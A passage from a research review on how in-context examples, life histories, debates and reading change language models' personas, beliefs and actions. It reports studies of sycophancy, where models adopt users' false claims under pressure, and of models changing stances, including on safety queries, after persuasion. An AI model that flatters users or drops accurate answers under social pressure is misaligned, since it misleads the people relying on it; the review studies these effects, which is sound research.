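Another approach is to ask about something the examples do not cover. For instance, after 64 lies about cars, an experiment could test whether Martin also keeps a lost wallet or cheats on his taxes. The context contains no answer for the model to copy, so a change in these answers would suggest that the model had inferred something about Martin's character.

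### Effects beyond the questions in the examples

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes an experiment in which researchers put varying numbers of facts associated with a persona in the context of Llama 3.3 70B. They used 15 historical personas, among them the medieval scientist Ibn al-Haytham and an unnamed radio engineer from the 1930s. The model answered 25 prompts for each persona, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether it identified itself as that person and whether its worldview matched the persona's.

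For some personas, the facts led the model to adopt the identity in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. Copying seems a poor explanation, because the model had to get from particular facts to an identity and a general outlook. It appears to have inferred from the examples who was speaking.

For more obscure personas, however, adoption was 0 per cent. The network probably could play them, because a system prompt that assigned the persona produced nearly complete adoption on average across all 15. The facts probably failed to identify the person. Here, a short persona prompt had a stronger effect than a list of examples. Similarly, "You are Martin, a dishonest car dealer" could change a model's answers more than 30 facts that would fit any dealer on Harrow Street.

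In this experiment, the model's internal representations of which statements are true did not shift to match the persona, even when its behaviour did. This held for every persona, with either 10 or 32 facts in the context. A model can apparently answer new questions as Ibn al-Haytham would without representing his beliefs as true, so we should not conclude from the change in behaviour that the model's own view of the world has changed.

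*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures how eliciting one trait affects others, an effect it calls spillover. Across three models, traits tended to rise and fall in groups. One group included narcissism, a liking for risk, and claims to be superintelligent, and another included honesty, humility, cooperation, and duty-based ethics. These groups partly resemble the correlations between related traits in people. Learning only how to answer the questions shown would not explain this pattern.

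Spillover was hard to predict in any particular case. The best predictions came from assuming that a model would behave like other models on which the researchers had used the same method and data. Of the methods they compared, system prompts and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, had the most similar spillover, but the correlation was only 0.58.

In these experiments, the method used to elicit a trait systematically influenced which other traits changed. This does not fit well with a simple version of the account that Marks and colleagues give in *The Persona Selection Model*. If eliciting a trait meant only selecting a character who has it, the method should not matter much. The traits that stay fixed under a persona prompt may therefore not be the ones that stay fixed under a hundred examples, even when both methods change the trait they target.

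### Larger models and full context windows

Larger models seem to respond more to examples. Miehling and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to steer than smaller ones, and Bigelow and colleagues got a consistent result when they compared the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A trait that looks fixed in a small model after a few examples may therefore change in a larger one.

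Arora and colleagues covered a wider range of model sizes, from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 405 billion. They gave seven post-trained models as many examples as would fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. The tasks included three of the yes/no personality tests, along with reasoning questions and harmful requests.

The formulas fitted some of these models much better than others. The typical error was about 9 per cent of the average probability for Llama 3.1 405B and about 7 per cent for the version with 8 billion weights. For the two Gemma models with 2 billion weights, it was between 22 and 29 per cent with every formula. These figures cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how well the formulas fitted the personality tests alone. But they suggest that the neat curves from Bigelow and colleagues' experiment may not hold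 for every model.

Because many of the models got worse near the end of the context window, Arora and colleagues analysed only the first 90 per cent of it. The theory treats each added example as more evidence, but a model can use that evidence only if it can still process the text properly. If a trait seems to return to its default after a very large number of examples, the experimenter should check whether the model has also become worse at ordinary tasks.

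### Does post-training make models less responsive?

Almost all the personality experiments above used post-trained models, and post-training may affect how much a model learns from examples. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish two uses of examples. In the first, examples help a model show an ability it already has, such as translating a sentence. In the second, which they call "in-context steerability", the model has to replace its usual answer with a different one, for instance to predict how a particular person will answer a survey. The second use is much closer to what a persona requires.

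They collected more than 90 tasks of this second kind and compared the base and post-trained versions of three models. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So post-training had made the models worse at using examples to depart from their usual answers, but not at using examples in general.

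Accuracy understates the change because it measures only whether a model's first choice is correct. Sorensen and colleagues also report how much probability each model gave to the correct answer. In one task, the prompt included up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model predicted the next one. The probabilities in this table are geometric averages calculated from their results.

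| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Probability of the person's answer, base | Probability of the person's answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The post-trained Gemma and Qwen models picked the right answer nearly as often as their base versions did. But when they were wrong, they were usually very confident and gave almost no probability to what the person really said.

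Llama 3.1 8B changed much less, both on this task and on the other multiple-choice tasks. Post-training made the probabilities worse in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it made them worse in 11 comparisons, better in 3 and no different in 11. Arora and colleagues' conclusion that post-training changes only the starting odds also comes from Llama 3.1 8B, and it may be less true of Gemma and Qwen.

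It is not clear whether post-training lowered these models' starting point or slowed their learning, because Sorensen and colleagues averaged the results over all numbers of examples, and either change would make the average worse. One explanation they suggest is that post-training gives a model initial expectations so strong that examples don't easily override them. That would lower the starting point, and more examples could in principle make up for it. But the examples had to fit into 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so the study doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of them.

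The earlier post-trained Gemma and Qwen models that Bigelow and colleagues tested did adopt the dark-triad personas when given enough examples. The results may differ because every example in that experiment showed the same extreme character, whereas a real person's survey answers are mixed, and 21 of them may leave the next one hard to guess. A model that needs strong and consistent evidence could therefore adopt an extreme persona but still do badly at predicting a real person's answers.

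Training can also reverse low responsiveness. Sorensen and colleagues took the base versions of the same three models and trained them on series of examples from many people and sources. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models gave more probability to the correct answer than the base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons, and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in only 3 of the 15 and mostly stayed the same.

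A trait can therefore stay unchanged after a set of examples because the model responds weakly to examples of any kind, rather than because the trait is special. An experimenter who finds that 20 examples leave a model's honesty unchanged should check whether 20 examples can change another trait, such as its taste in music.

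## Experiments with long life histories and fictional settings

A life history describes a person directly, often with reasons for what they do, whereas a model given a set of examples has to infer who is answering. These histories can run to thousands of words. Most experiments with them come from researchers who want language models to stand in for survey respondents. They give a model a long account of a person, ask it survey questions and compare its answers with those of real people. The experiments are designed to measure accuracy about people, so their results need some interpretation to determine whether a long account changes a model's default traits.

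### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected life histories from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours, asking scripted open questions and its own follow-ups. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, and the researchers put each one into a model's context. The participants also answered surveys, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated all of these two weeks later, which showed how consistent their answers were.

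On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, a model that had only a participant's demographic details chose the participant's answer 60.4 per cent of the time. With the interview, it did so 69.4 per cent of the time. When participants answered the questions twice, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. If that is taken as a realistic ceiling, the interview closed a little under half of the gap left by demographic details alone.

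The researchers also tried a one-paragraph persona that each participant had written about themselves. In the first version of the study, titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, they divided each score by the participants' own consistency. On the social survey, the 6,500-word interview scored 0.85, the demographic details 0.71 and the self-written persona 0.70. On the Big Five personality test, however, the self-written persona scored 0.75, close to the interview's 0.80 and well above the 0.55 for demographic details.

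The interviews did not improve predictions of how people played the economic games. The models also remained "hyper-rational", meaning their choices followed economic theory more closely than people's do. An open model that Park and colleagues trained further on other participants' data had the same problem. Hyper-rationality may therefore be a trait that a long account leaves unchanged. But a life history may reveal little about how someone would divide money with a stranger, so the model may have lacked the evidence to depart from its default.

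Some evidence suggests that the interviews weakened a political default. The model's accuracy on the social survey differed between ideological groups by 12.35 percentage points with demographic prompts and by 7.85 with interviews. A model whose default answers lean one way would show such a gap, because it would be right more often about people who lean the same way. However, people also talk about politics in interviews, so the gap may have narrowed simply because the model found their opinions there.

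### Backstories written by a model

Real interviews are expensive and hard to share. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had language models invent life histories instead. They prompted models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 replies, which they call backstories. In one, a narrator in their sixties remembers going to school hungry. The backstories averaged roughly 500 tokens, or just under 400 words.

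The researchers matched backstories to real respondents with similar demographic profiles and added the respondents' demographic details to the backstories. They then asked base models questions from three Pew Research Center surveys. For comparison, they used two short prompts: a biography made from a template and a list of questions and answers about demographics.

They measured the difference between the models' answers and people's as a Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one distribution into the other, so a lower distance means a closer match. The table compares the better of the two short prompts with the backstories that the models wrote freely, each matched to the most similar respondent. The last column gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample.

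| Survey topic | Llama 3 70B, short prompt | Llama 3 70B, backstory | Mixtral 8x22B, short prompt | Mixtral 8x22B, backstory | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

For Llama, the backstory reduced the distance by 3 to 10 per cent. For Mixtral, it reduced the distance on one survey and increased it on the other two. Another kind of backstory, which the model wrote to fit a given demographic profile, worked better for Mixtral but worse for Llama. The abstract gives gains of up to 18 and 27 per cent, but these percentages appear in the paper as differences between well-matched and randomly assigned backstories.

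The random backstories control for length. With Llama on the first survey, they produced a distance of 0.270, worse than either short prompt. The model must have been using the content of the stories, since a story about the wrong person moved its answers away from the right ones.

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) made the backstories longer by simulating an interview. A base model answered a series of open questions with its earlier answers in context, and a second model rejected replies that contradicted those answers or made no sense. The transcripts averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000.

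The experiments tested whether a model answers as a member of a group would, which the paper calls deep binding, or as outsiders imagine that member would. They used questions about how American Democrats and Republicans see each other. For instance, people tend to exaggerate how extreme the other party's view of them is. A model playing a Republican should make the same mistake, even if it has better information about Democrats.

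Kang and colleagues compared the transcripts with three short prompts: a demographic question list, a template biography and a description addressed to the model as "you". They report a best-case improvement of 87 per cent in Wasserstein distance. In further tests, both the length and consistency of the transcripts contributed to the improvement.

Both studies relied on base models, which have no settled character, so they provide little evidence about whether a backstory can displace a default persona. Moon and colleagues call post-trained models "completely unsuitable" for the task. They report that such models wrote short, evasive life histories and, when given a backstory, chose only positive and helpful actions. Kang and colleagues describe chat models as often falling back on a liberal, professional and cautious voice. These observations suggest that the default Assistant persona can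 persist even when a model is given a page of biography.

### Hundreds of recorded answers

A person's own past answers can also serve as a long account. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions in four waves, taking 2.42 hours on average. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and included repeats of well-known experiments. Researchers call a model with one person's answers in its context a digital twin of that person.

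*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the twins correctly answered 72 per cent of questions kept out of their context, which is 88 per cent of the accuracy that people's own consistency would allow. It also reports that the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. A twin can therefore predict many of a person's answers and still fail to react as people do when an experimenter changes the situation.

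Questions held back from the same survey are also a fairly easy test, because they tend to resemble the questions in the context. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* used a harder test. It invited the original participants to entirely new studies with new materials, then compared each person's answers with their twin's. The title refers to the five main distortions it describes.

Park and colleagues measured how much such distortions shrink when the model is given longer accounts of a person. With demographic prompts, the simulated people varied too little, and their attitudes lined up too neatly along a single dimension. Giving the model both the interview and the person's survey answers reduced the typical distortion by about half. Accuracy on the social survey was 72.8 per cent with both, 69.3 per cent with survey answers alone and 69.4 per cent with the interview alone. The second long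 account added much less than the first, as a theory with diminishing returns would predict.

Too little variety might mean that a default persona is pulling every character towards the same answers, but it could also come from cautious guessing. If 70 per cent of people with a certain background support a policy, the best single guess about each of them is that they support it. A model that always makes this guess will be right 70 per cent of the time and show no variety. Low variety is therefore weak evidence of a fixed trait unless the experimenter also looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

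### Adding one trait to a long profile

A longer description can also weaken the effect of each statement in it. Zhou and colleagues measured how much a single trait changed a model's answers in a short prompt and in a full profile of an invented person. In the base versions of six small models, the trait's effect on the log-odds in the full profile was only 2 to 10 per cent of its effect in the short prompt. In the post-trained Qwen models, it was about 9 to 12.5 per cent.

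For example, a trait that raised the probability of an answer from 50 to 85 per cent when it appeared alone would raise it to about 55 per cent at most in a full profile.

This does not fit the simplest version of the Bayesian account, in which an independent piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever it appears. The rest of the profile may already imply the trait, so stating it adds little. Or the model may give less weight to one line in a long text, especially if the line is poorly placed. Zhou and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The remaining effects were also so small that rounding error mattered. In one base model, it was larger than the effect itself, so the researchers had to repeat the measurement at higher precision.

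If an experimenter adds "he lies to customers" to a ten-page biography of Martin and the model's answers as Martin stay the same, the model's honesty could still be easy to change. The same sentence might have had a large effect without the rest of the biography.

### Can a fuller character make a better villain?

Fiction can test default traits more directly, because a character may want what post-training discourages. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) presents the Moral RolePlay benchmark, in which models play characters from across the moral spectrum. The models played benevolent characters well but were consistently less faithful to antagonists. They struggled most to portray deceit, manipulation and selfishness. A model's skill at general conversation did not reliably predict how well it played a villain.

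The authors attribute the difficulty to a conflict with safety training, and the most difficult traits fit this explanation. But a deceitful character may also be harder to write, since the model has to keep track of what is true, what the character claims and what the other characters believe. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model would help separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues found earlier that characters usually committed a theft or deception when the persona called for it. That finding and this result can both be true if a model makes the villain do the deed but plays him badly. For example, Martin might tell a buyer that the brakes are new and then urge her to have a mechanic check them. He would pass a test that counted lies, but a judge of the whole performance would mark him down.

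It is unclear whether a fuller character or scene would narrow the gap. The main result of *Too Good to be Bad* compares different kinds of character rather than short and long descriptions of the same one. Moon and colleagues' experience with post-trained models suggests that biography alone may not be enough. A scene might do more, given the earlier evidence that a task's narrative framing can explain more of a model's behaviour than its persona does.

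An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same villain in three forms: a one-line description, a ten-page biography, and a short description with a scene in which lying is the obvious next move. Judges who didn't know which form the model had received would rate the villain's actions and the quality of the portrayal separately. They would also need to compare replies from the same point in the conversation, since the portrayal can weaken over many turns.

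### When the account contains the answer

Even a large gain in accuracy about a person does not prove that a model's default traits have changed, because a long life history may state or strongly imply the answers to the test. This is the contained-answer problem. Suppose Martin's life history mentions that he once sold worn brakes as new. A model could use this to predict that he will lie about a gearbox without becoming more willing to deceive anyone itself.

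Some accounts are designed to include information that helps the model answer a personality test. *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research* (2025) uses interview questions based on personality theory to draw out information about the traits that the simulation is meant to show. This is a sensible way to build an accurate simulation, but a model that is given an interview about someone's self-discipline and then gives suitable answers to a test of conscientiousness may only have understood what it read.

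Park and colleagues' interviews cover some of the same themes as the social survey but not the personality test or the economic games. The gain on the personality test therefore suggests that the model inferred something that participants were not directly asked about in the interviews. In another comparison, the researchers gave the model a participant's survey answers, except those in the same category as the question. The model then scored 0.76 on the scale adjusted for people's consistency, compared with 0.71 when given demographic details and 0.85 when given the interview. Much of a long account's value may come from material closely related to the question.

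The researchers also removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, and the model still scored 0.79, keeping more than half of the full interview's advantage over demographic details. If each answer had appeared in only one passage, the cut should have removed about 80 per cent of that advantage. Either the model used a general picture of the person, or people had revealed the same things several times.

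A model can form such a picture without taking on the persona. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using language models to simulate people, recommends asking the model to predict as an expert rather than to role-play, as a remedy for sycophantic answers. An honest expert can correctly predict a liar's behaviour, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model's own tendencies have changed.

The answers may also come from training rather than the context. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which uses the Twin-2K data, notes that its analysis did not check whether the classic tasks were in the models' training data. A model trained on descriptions of a famous experiment could reproduce its usual result whatever account it was given. This is one reason to test twins on new materials, as the follow-up study did.

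An average score can also rise without any change in the traits that people suspect are fixed. The social survey in Park and colleagues' study had 177 core questions, many of them on matters where a default persona has no strong leaning, such as how often someone goes to church. A model could become much more accurate on these questions while its answers about cruelty or fairness stayed the same.

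Answers can also change a great deal without becoming more accurate. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, Zhou and colleagues found that the version whose answers changed most with the persona matched human survey results less well. Most of this loss of accuracy disappeared once they corrected for overconfidence. But the models still got the direction of differences between groups right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy separately from how far answers move from the default.

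*What People Almost Did* (2026) makes a related distinction between predicting behaviour and explaining it. A simulation may correctly predict that teenagers will post less on a social network, but showing that they do so out of fear requires evidence about their reasoning. Similarly, if a model matches a dishonest person's answers, that is evidence that it predicts them well, but showing that the model itself has become more dishonest requires separate evidence.

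### Separating prediction from role-play

To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the same model to predict a person's choice in one conversation, and to play that person and make the choice in another. The experiment would start with real people who had the chance to lie for a small bonus and focus on those who lied, because their behaviour conflicts with the Assistant's default honesty. Editors would remove any passage about the test or similar choices from each person's life history, but keep indirect evidence of character.

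In the first conversation, the model would read the edited history and estimate the chance that the person lied. In the second, it would read the same history, play the person and choose whether to lie, without being told what the person did. The four possible results would have different explanations.

| Prediction about the person | Choice in the role-play | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | Lies | The account has changed the model's behaviour in the role |
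| Lies | Tells the truth | The model recognises the person's dishonesty but its default persists |
| Tells the truth | Tells the truth | The account gives too little evidence, or the model has overlooked it |
| Tells the truth | Lies | The role-play exaggerates the character or follows a stereotype |

The second result would be the clearest evidence of a trait that survives a long context, because the model would have shown that it had the information it needed. The third would provide almost no evidence about the trait. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish these two results, since the role-play answer is wrong in both.

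Several controls would make the results easier to interpret. Human readers should also predict each person's choice from the edited history, because a model might expect honesty from everyone by default. Each history should have a counterpart of the same length about someone who told the truth, to separate the effect of content from the effect of length. The experimenter should count refusals to play the role separately and measure the log-odds of lying. Repeating the experiment with a one-line persona, a page and a full interview would show whether the gap between prediction and role-play closes as the account gets longer.

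The same comparison could help explain why the models in Park and colleagues' study remained hyper-rational in the economic games. If a model predicted that a participant would share the money but kept it when playing the role of that participant, missing information would be a poor explanation for its choice. If it also predicted that the participant would keep the money, the interview may not have contained enough evidence of their generosity.

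## Experiments with debate, persuasion and reading

Even when nobody has given a model a character to play, it can answer a political question differently after a long argument about free speech or after reading a book by a conservative philosopher. Experiments of this kind resemble ordinary use more than role-play does. But a changed answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have answered differently by chance, gone along with the other speaker or made sensible use of something it read.

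### Asking the same question before and after

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after they discussed or read something. To measure stated beliefs, they made the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they asked what the model would do or gave it simulated tools, and another model judged which side the action favoured. In a test of views on immigration, for example, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny a traveller with missing documents.

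The debates and persuasion attempts covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, each run with three random seeds. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether street artists may perform with loudspeakers before it has processed their permits. The safety queries were requests that one model accepted and another refused. In a debate, two models from different developers started with opposite views and tried to convince each other. In a persuasion attempt, one model tried for ten rounds to change the other's view with a set technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy.

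The reading experiment used 51 political questions and 14 texts, seven conservative and seven progressive. The texts ranged from Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* to a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. A model received up to 80,000 words of one text and summarised it. In a separate condition, it researched the same work on the web.

The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion figures are for citing facts.

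| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The web research probably had less effect because the research agents took in only short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons.

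Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagreed, and their instructions for writing the dilemmas ruled out any obviously correct answer. The debate and persuasion figures therefore don't measure what share of a model's opinions an argument can change. A question about hurting a defenceless animal would have been excluded, for example, so the experiment provides little evidence about the traits that looked most fixed under persona prompts.

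Some of the changes may also have been towards greater caution. Claude often refused the safety queries, which Geng and colleagues say made it more likely to persuade the other model that a query was harmful. Claude appears to have been GPT-5's usual opponent, so GPT-5's high figures may include many cases where it first accepted a request and then refused it.

### What a longer context adds

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the context, which makes their study more relevant here than most. They measured GPT-5 and Claude after 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion that used either facts or empathy. Most of the change in stated beliefs came in the first two rounds, after which beliefs settled, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew. A test that stopped after two rounds would therefore have underestimated the change in actions.

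The stated beliefs may have settled because each new argument had less effect than the last. The actions may have started further from their crossover points and so needed more evidence to change. The later rounds may also have discussed practical details that mattered more for choosing an action.

In the reading experiment, the researchers compared the effects of reading 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of four texts. With the two conservative texts, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, longer reading generally changed more answers. With the two progressive texts, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, any change usually came early, and models that had not changed their answers by then generally did not do so even after much more reading.

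The models already gave mostly progressive answers, so they had less room to move in that direction. Geng and colleagues use this to explain why progressive texts had smaller effects overall, and it could also explain why extra length added so little. They chose these four texts for producing observable changes, so the results may not hold for other books.

Another of their tests compared full texts with much shorter excerpts, using three conservative texts and ten political topics, for 30 combinations. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases after reading the full texts, and in 76.7 per cent after reading only the ten sentences from each text closest in meaning to the topic. If each combination counted once, that is 23 answers instead of 27. With 50 sentences, Grok again changed 90 per cent of its answers. Most of the effect of a book could therefore come from a paragraph or two.

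In the reverse test, Geng and colleagues deleted the 200 most relevant sentences and kept the rest. Grok still changed 90 per cent of its answers. They conclude that the broad framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. But the two tests together suggest that either a few relevant sentences or the rest of the book was enough to change Grok's answers.

The rest of the book may act as an unintended persona prompt. Thousands of sentences by a conservative author are evidence about who is speaking, even if none mentions gun control. The reading instructions may have strengthened this effect. They called for a summary of the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", and the model may have gone on to answer the political questions in the same spirit.

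### How often would the answers change anyway?

Some answers change just because a model is asked the same question twice. If a model supports stricter gun laws nine times out of ten, there is an 18 per cent chance that its answers in two separate conversations will differ, even though its tendency hasn't changed. That is more than GPT-5's 13.5 per cent after reading. The problem is worse on contested questions, because a model is more likely to be nearly undecided on them.

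Geng and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to ask every question again with nothing in between. Their statistical test for the reading experiment checks whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero. But a share can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce an average above zero. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an account of the study by Geng, cites significance tests as evidence that the shifts are systematic. It also reports that models moved to the right after conservative texts and to the left after progressive ones, which is better evidence because random variation would not follow the politics of the text.

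The web research condition is a rough substitute for the missing control. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its stated beliefs after research, so its answers must be fairly stable when little relevant text comes between them. The 13.5 per cent it changed after reading is therefore probably a real effect, though the study's separate figures for the 14 texts average only 10.4 per cent. Grok's 27.2 per cent after reading is also well above its 10.8 per cent after research. For DeepSeek, the difference between 12.2 and 10.1 per cent is too small to mean much.

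The same comparison casts doubt on many of the changes in behaviour. GPT-5 changed 10.1 per cent of its actions after reading and 9.9 per cent after research. Gemini changed between 23 and 33 per cent after reading, whatever the text, and between 18 and 32 per cent after research. These changes look like ordinary variation between runs. Grok is the clear exception. After reading four of the seven conservative texts, it changed 59 to 70 per cent of its actions, compared with 10 to 27 per cent after researching the same works.

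The debates have no similar substitute. GPT-5 and Claude both changed about 40 per cent of their actions, and the persuasion technique made no significant difference. The judge alone could produce many of these changes, because it has to put every compromise into one of two categories. In the street artists' case, for instance, a model proposed a pilot scheme with noise limits and on-site monitoring, and the judge counted this as letting the show go ahead. The best evidence of a real effect is that the changes in action grew with the number of rounds, since random variation should be about the same after two rounds as after ten.

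### Changed opinion or agreement with the other speaker?

Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which is known as sycophancy. If GPT-5 adopts its opponent's view for this reason, it might adopt the opposite view in its next debate, and we wouldn't learn much about its values from either answer. The debate instructions may have encouraged agreement, because they described the task as working with another agent to find the best response to a user.

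New facts seem to explain only a small part of the change in stated beliefs, because citing facts did not work much better than the other four persuasion techniques. With GPT-5, citing facts changed 72.7 per cent of stated beliefs, and the other techniques changed between 60.8 and 65.7 per cent. With Claude, appeals to empathy did slightly better than facts. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8 and 24.4 per cent of its stated beliefs, whichever technique its opponent used. However, an argument about values can also be a good reason to reconsider a moral dilemma.

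A cleaner test would keep the content the same and reverse the speaker's position. *SWAY* (2026) defines sycophancy in this way and measures it as

S = log((P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ))

Here P₊ is how often the model supports a position when the prompt nudges it towards that position, P₋ is how often it does so when nudged away, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a model would let the artists perform 80 per cent of the time when the speaker favours the performance and 8 per cent when the speaker opposes it, S is about 1, using base-10 logarithms. A score near zero means that the speaker's position makes little or no difference. One could apply this to Geng and colleagues' experiment by giving the same facts to a persuader on each side and comparing the answers.

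*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied who made a claim that conflicted with the model's answer to a factual question, attributing it either to the user or to a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 98 per cent when it came from the source. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively. A wish to please the user can't explain why the source had more influence. The models that accepted claims from users also accepted them from sources, so much of what looks like flattery may be a general readiness to accept claims in the context.

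The low figures for Opus 5 also suggest that a fixed trait can be a fault. The model kept its answer most of the time when a credible source contradicted it, including when a correction would have been justified, so its response to users alone makes it look more admirably independent than it is. These were questions of fact, and the result may not carry over to questions of values, such as whether the artists should perform, which a textbook can't settle.

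Researchers can also apply pressure without giving any information. In one test from *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), the user replies to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" o3-mini hardly ever changed its answer, while Llama 3.1 changed most often. Adding this challenge to a persuasion experiment would show how much of the change comes from disagreement alone. Without such a control, researchers can easily mistake good reasoning for weakness. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for labelling every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the user's rebuttal justified the change.

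More rounds of pressure don't always produce more agreement. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) had users disagree with models repeatedly in a debate. On average, o3-mini changed sides 0.01 times and DeepSeek-R1 0.08 times. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so the more developed arguments or the contested questions in Geng and colleagues' study may partly explain why it changed much more there.

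*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests five models that process both images and text under one turn of pressure and under several. When the user simply asserted a wrong answer, the models adopted it 57.9 per cent of the time after a single turn and 51.7 per cent after several. Simple assertion worked better than appeals to authority or popular opinion. Results varied between models. When the researchers scored the models' written reasoning instead of their final answers, only two of the five became less sycophantic with more turns.

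An extreme version of this test repeats one assertion without limit. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues use a repeated assertion to examine the common idea that a model must eventually adopt an answer it sees often enough. The title suggests that this isn't true of every answer. That would fit a Bayesian account in which the thousandth copy of a sentence adds almost no evidence, but it would be weak evidence about what a thousand different arguments could do.

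Agreement with an opponent can't directly explain the changes after reading, because the reading involved no opponent. But the model might have inferred that a user who supplies 80,000 words of Russell Kirk sympathises with him. Asking for a hostile review of the book instead of a summary would help to test this, because it would change the user's apparent sympathies but not the text.

### When a model reads its own earlier answers

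A personality test can itself become a long context if the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. Researchers normally ask a model each question in a new conversation, whereas a person remembers their earlier answers. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item Big Five test both ways.

They also ran the test three times without changing anything, which gives a baseline that the debate study lacked. In separate conversations, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 84 per cent of the items and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 87 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B repeated every answer. When the researchers changed the wording of the options or the randomness of sampling, keeping earlier answers in the context usually made responses more consistent.

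It also changed the answers themselves. The personality profiles of the two GPT models shifted most, and Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift depends on how well a model uses its context. The model's own early replies may have acted as examples, as they can in a long role-play.

The researchers then replaced all the models' earlier answers in the record with the neutral option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models had chosen only two or three times in 120. The GPT models now chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. Sandhan and colleagues take the GPT models' partial resistance as a sign of an intrinsic personality. But neutral answers reveal little about character, so the experiment may mainly measure how readily a model copies a pattern. A fairer test of personality would insert answers that a shy or quarrelsome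 person would give.

*CAPE* compares shorter and longer contexts, but only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. As the researchers kept more of the most recent answers, the model's responses came closer to those it gave with the full history. This suggests that length has a gradual effect in one old model, but the newer ones may behave differently.

Earlier answers can also help a model keep to an assigned role. The researchers had the GPT models play 32 fictional characters and compared their scores with human ratings of those characters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, keeping earlier answers in the conversation raised the share of answers that stayed the same across three runs from 35 to 51 per cent. The average error against the human ratings fell only slightly, from 6.94 to 6.45. Random answers had an average error of 8.21.

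### How much one or two lines can do

Some traits change with very little context. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed a model in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or told it that it had gone through one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. They then gave it a Big Five questionnaire and compared its scores with a baseline from five neutral trials, whose scores varied very little.

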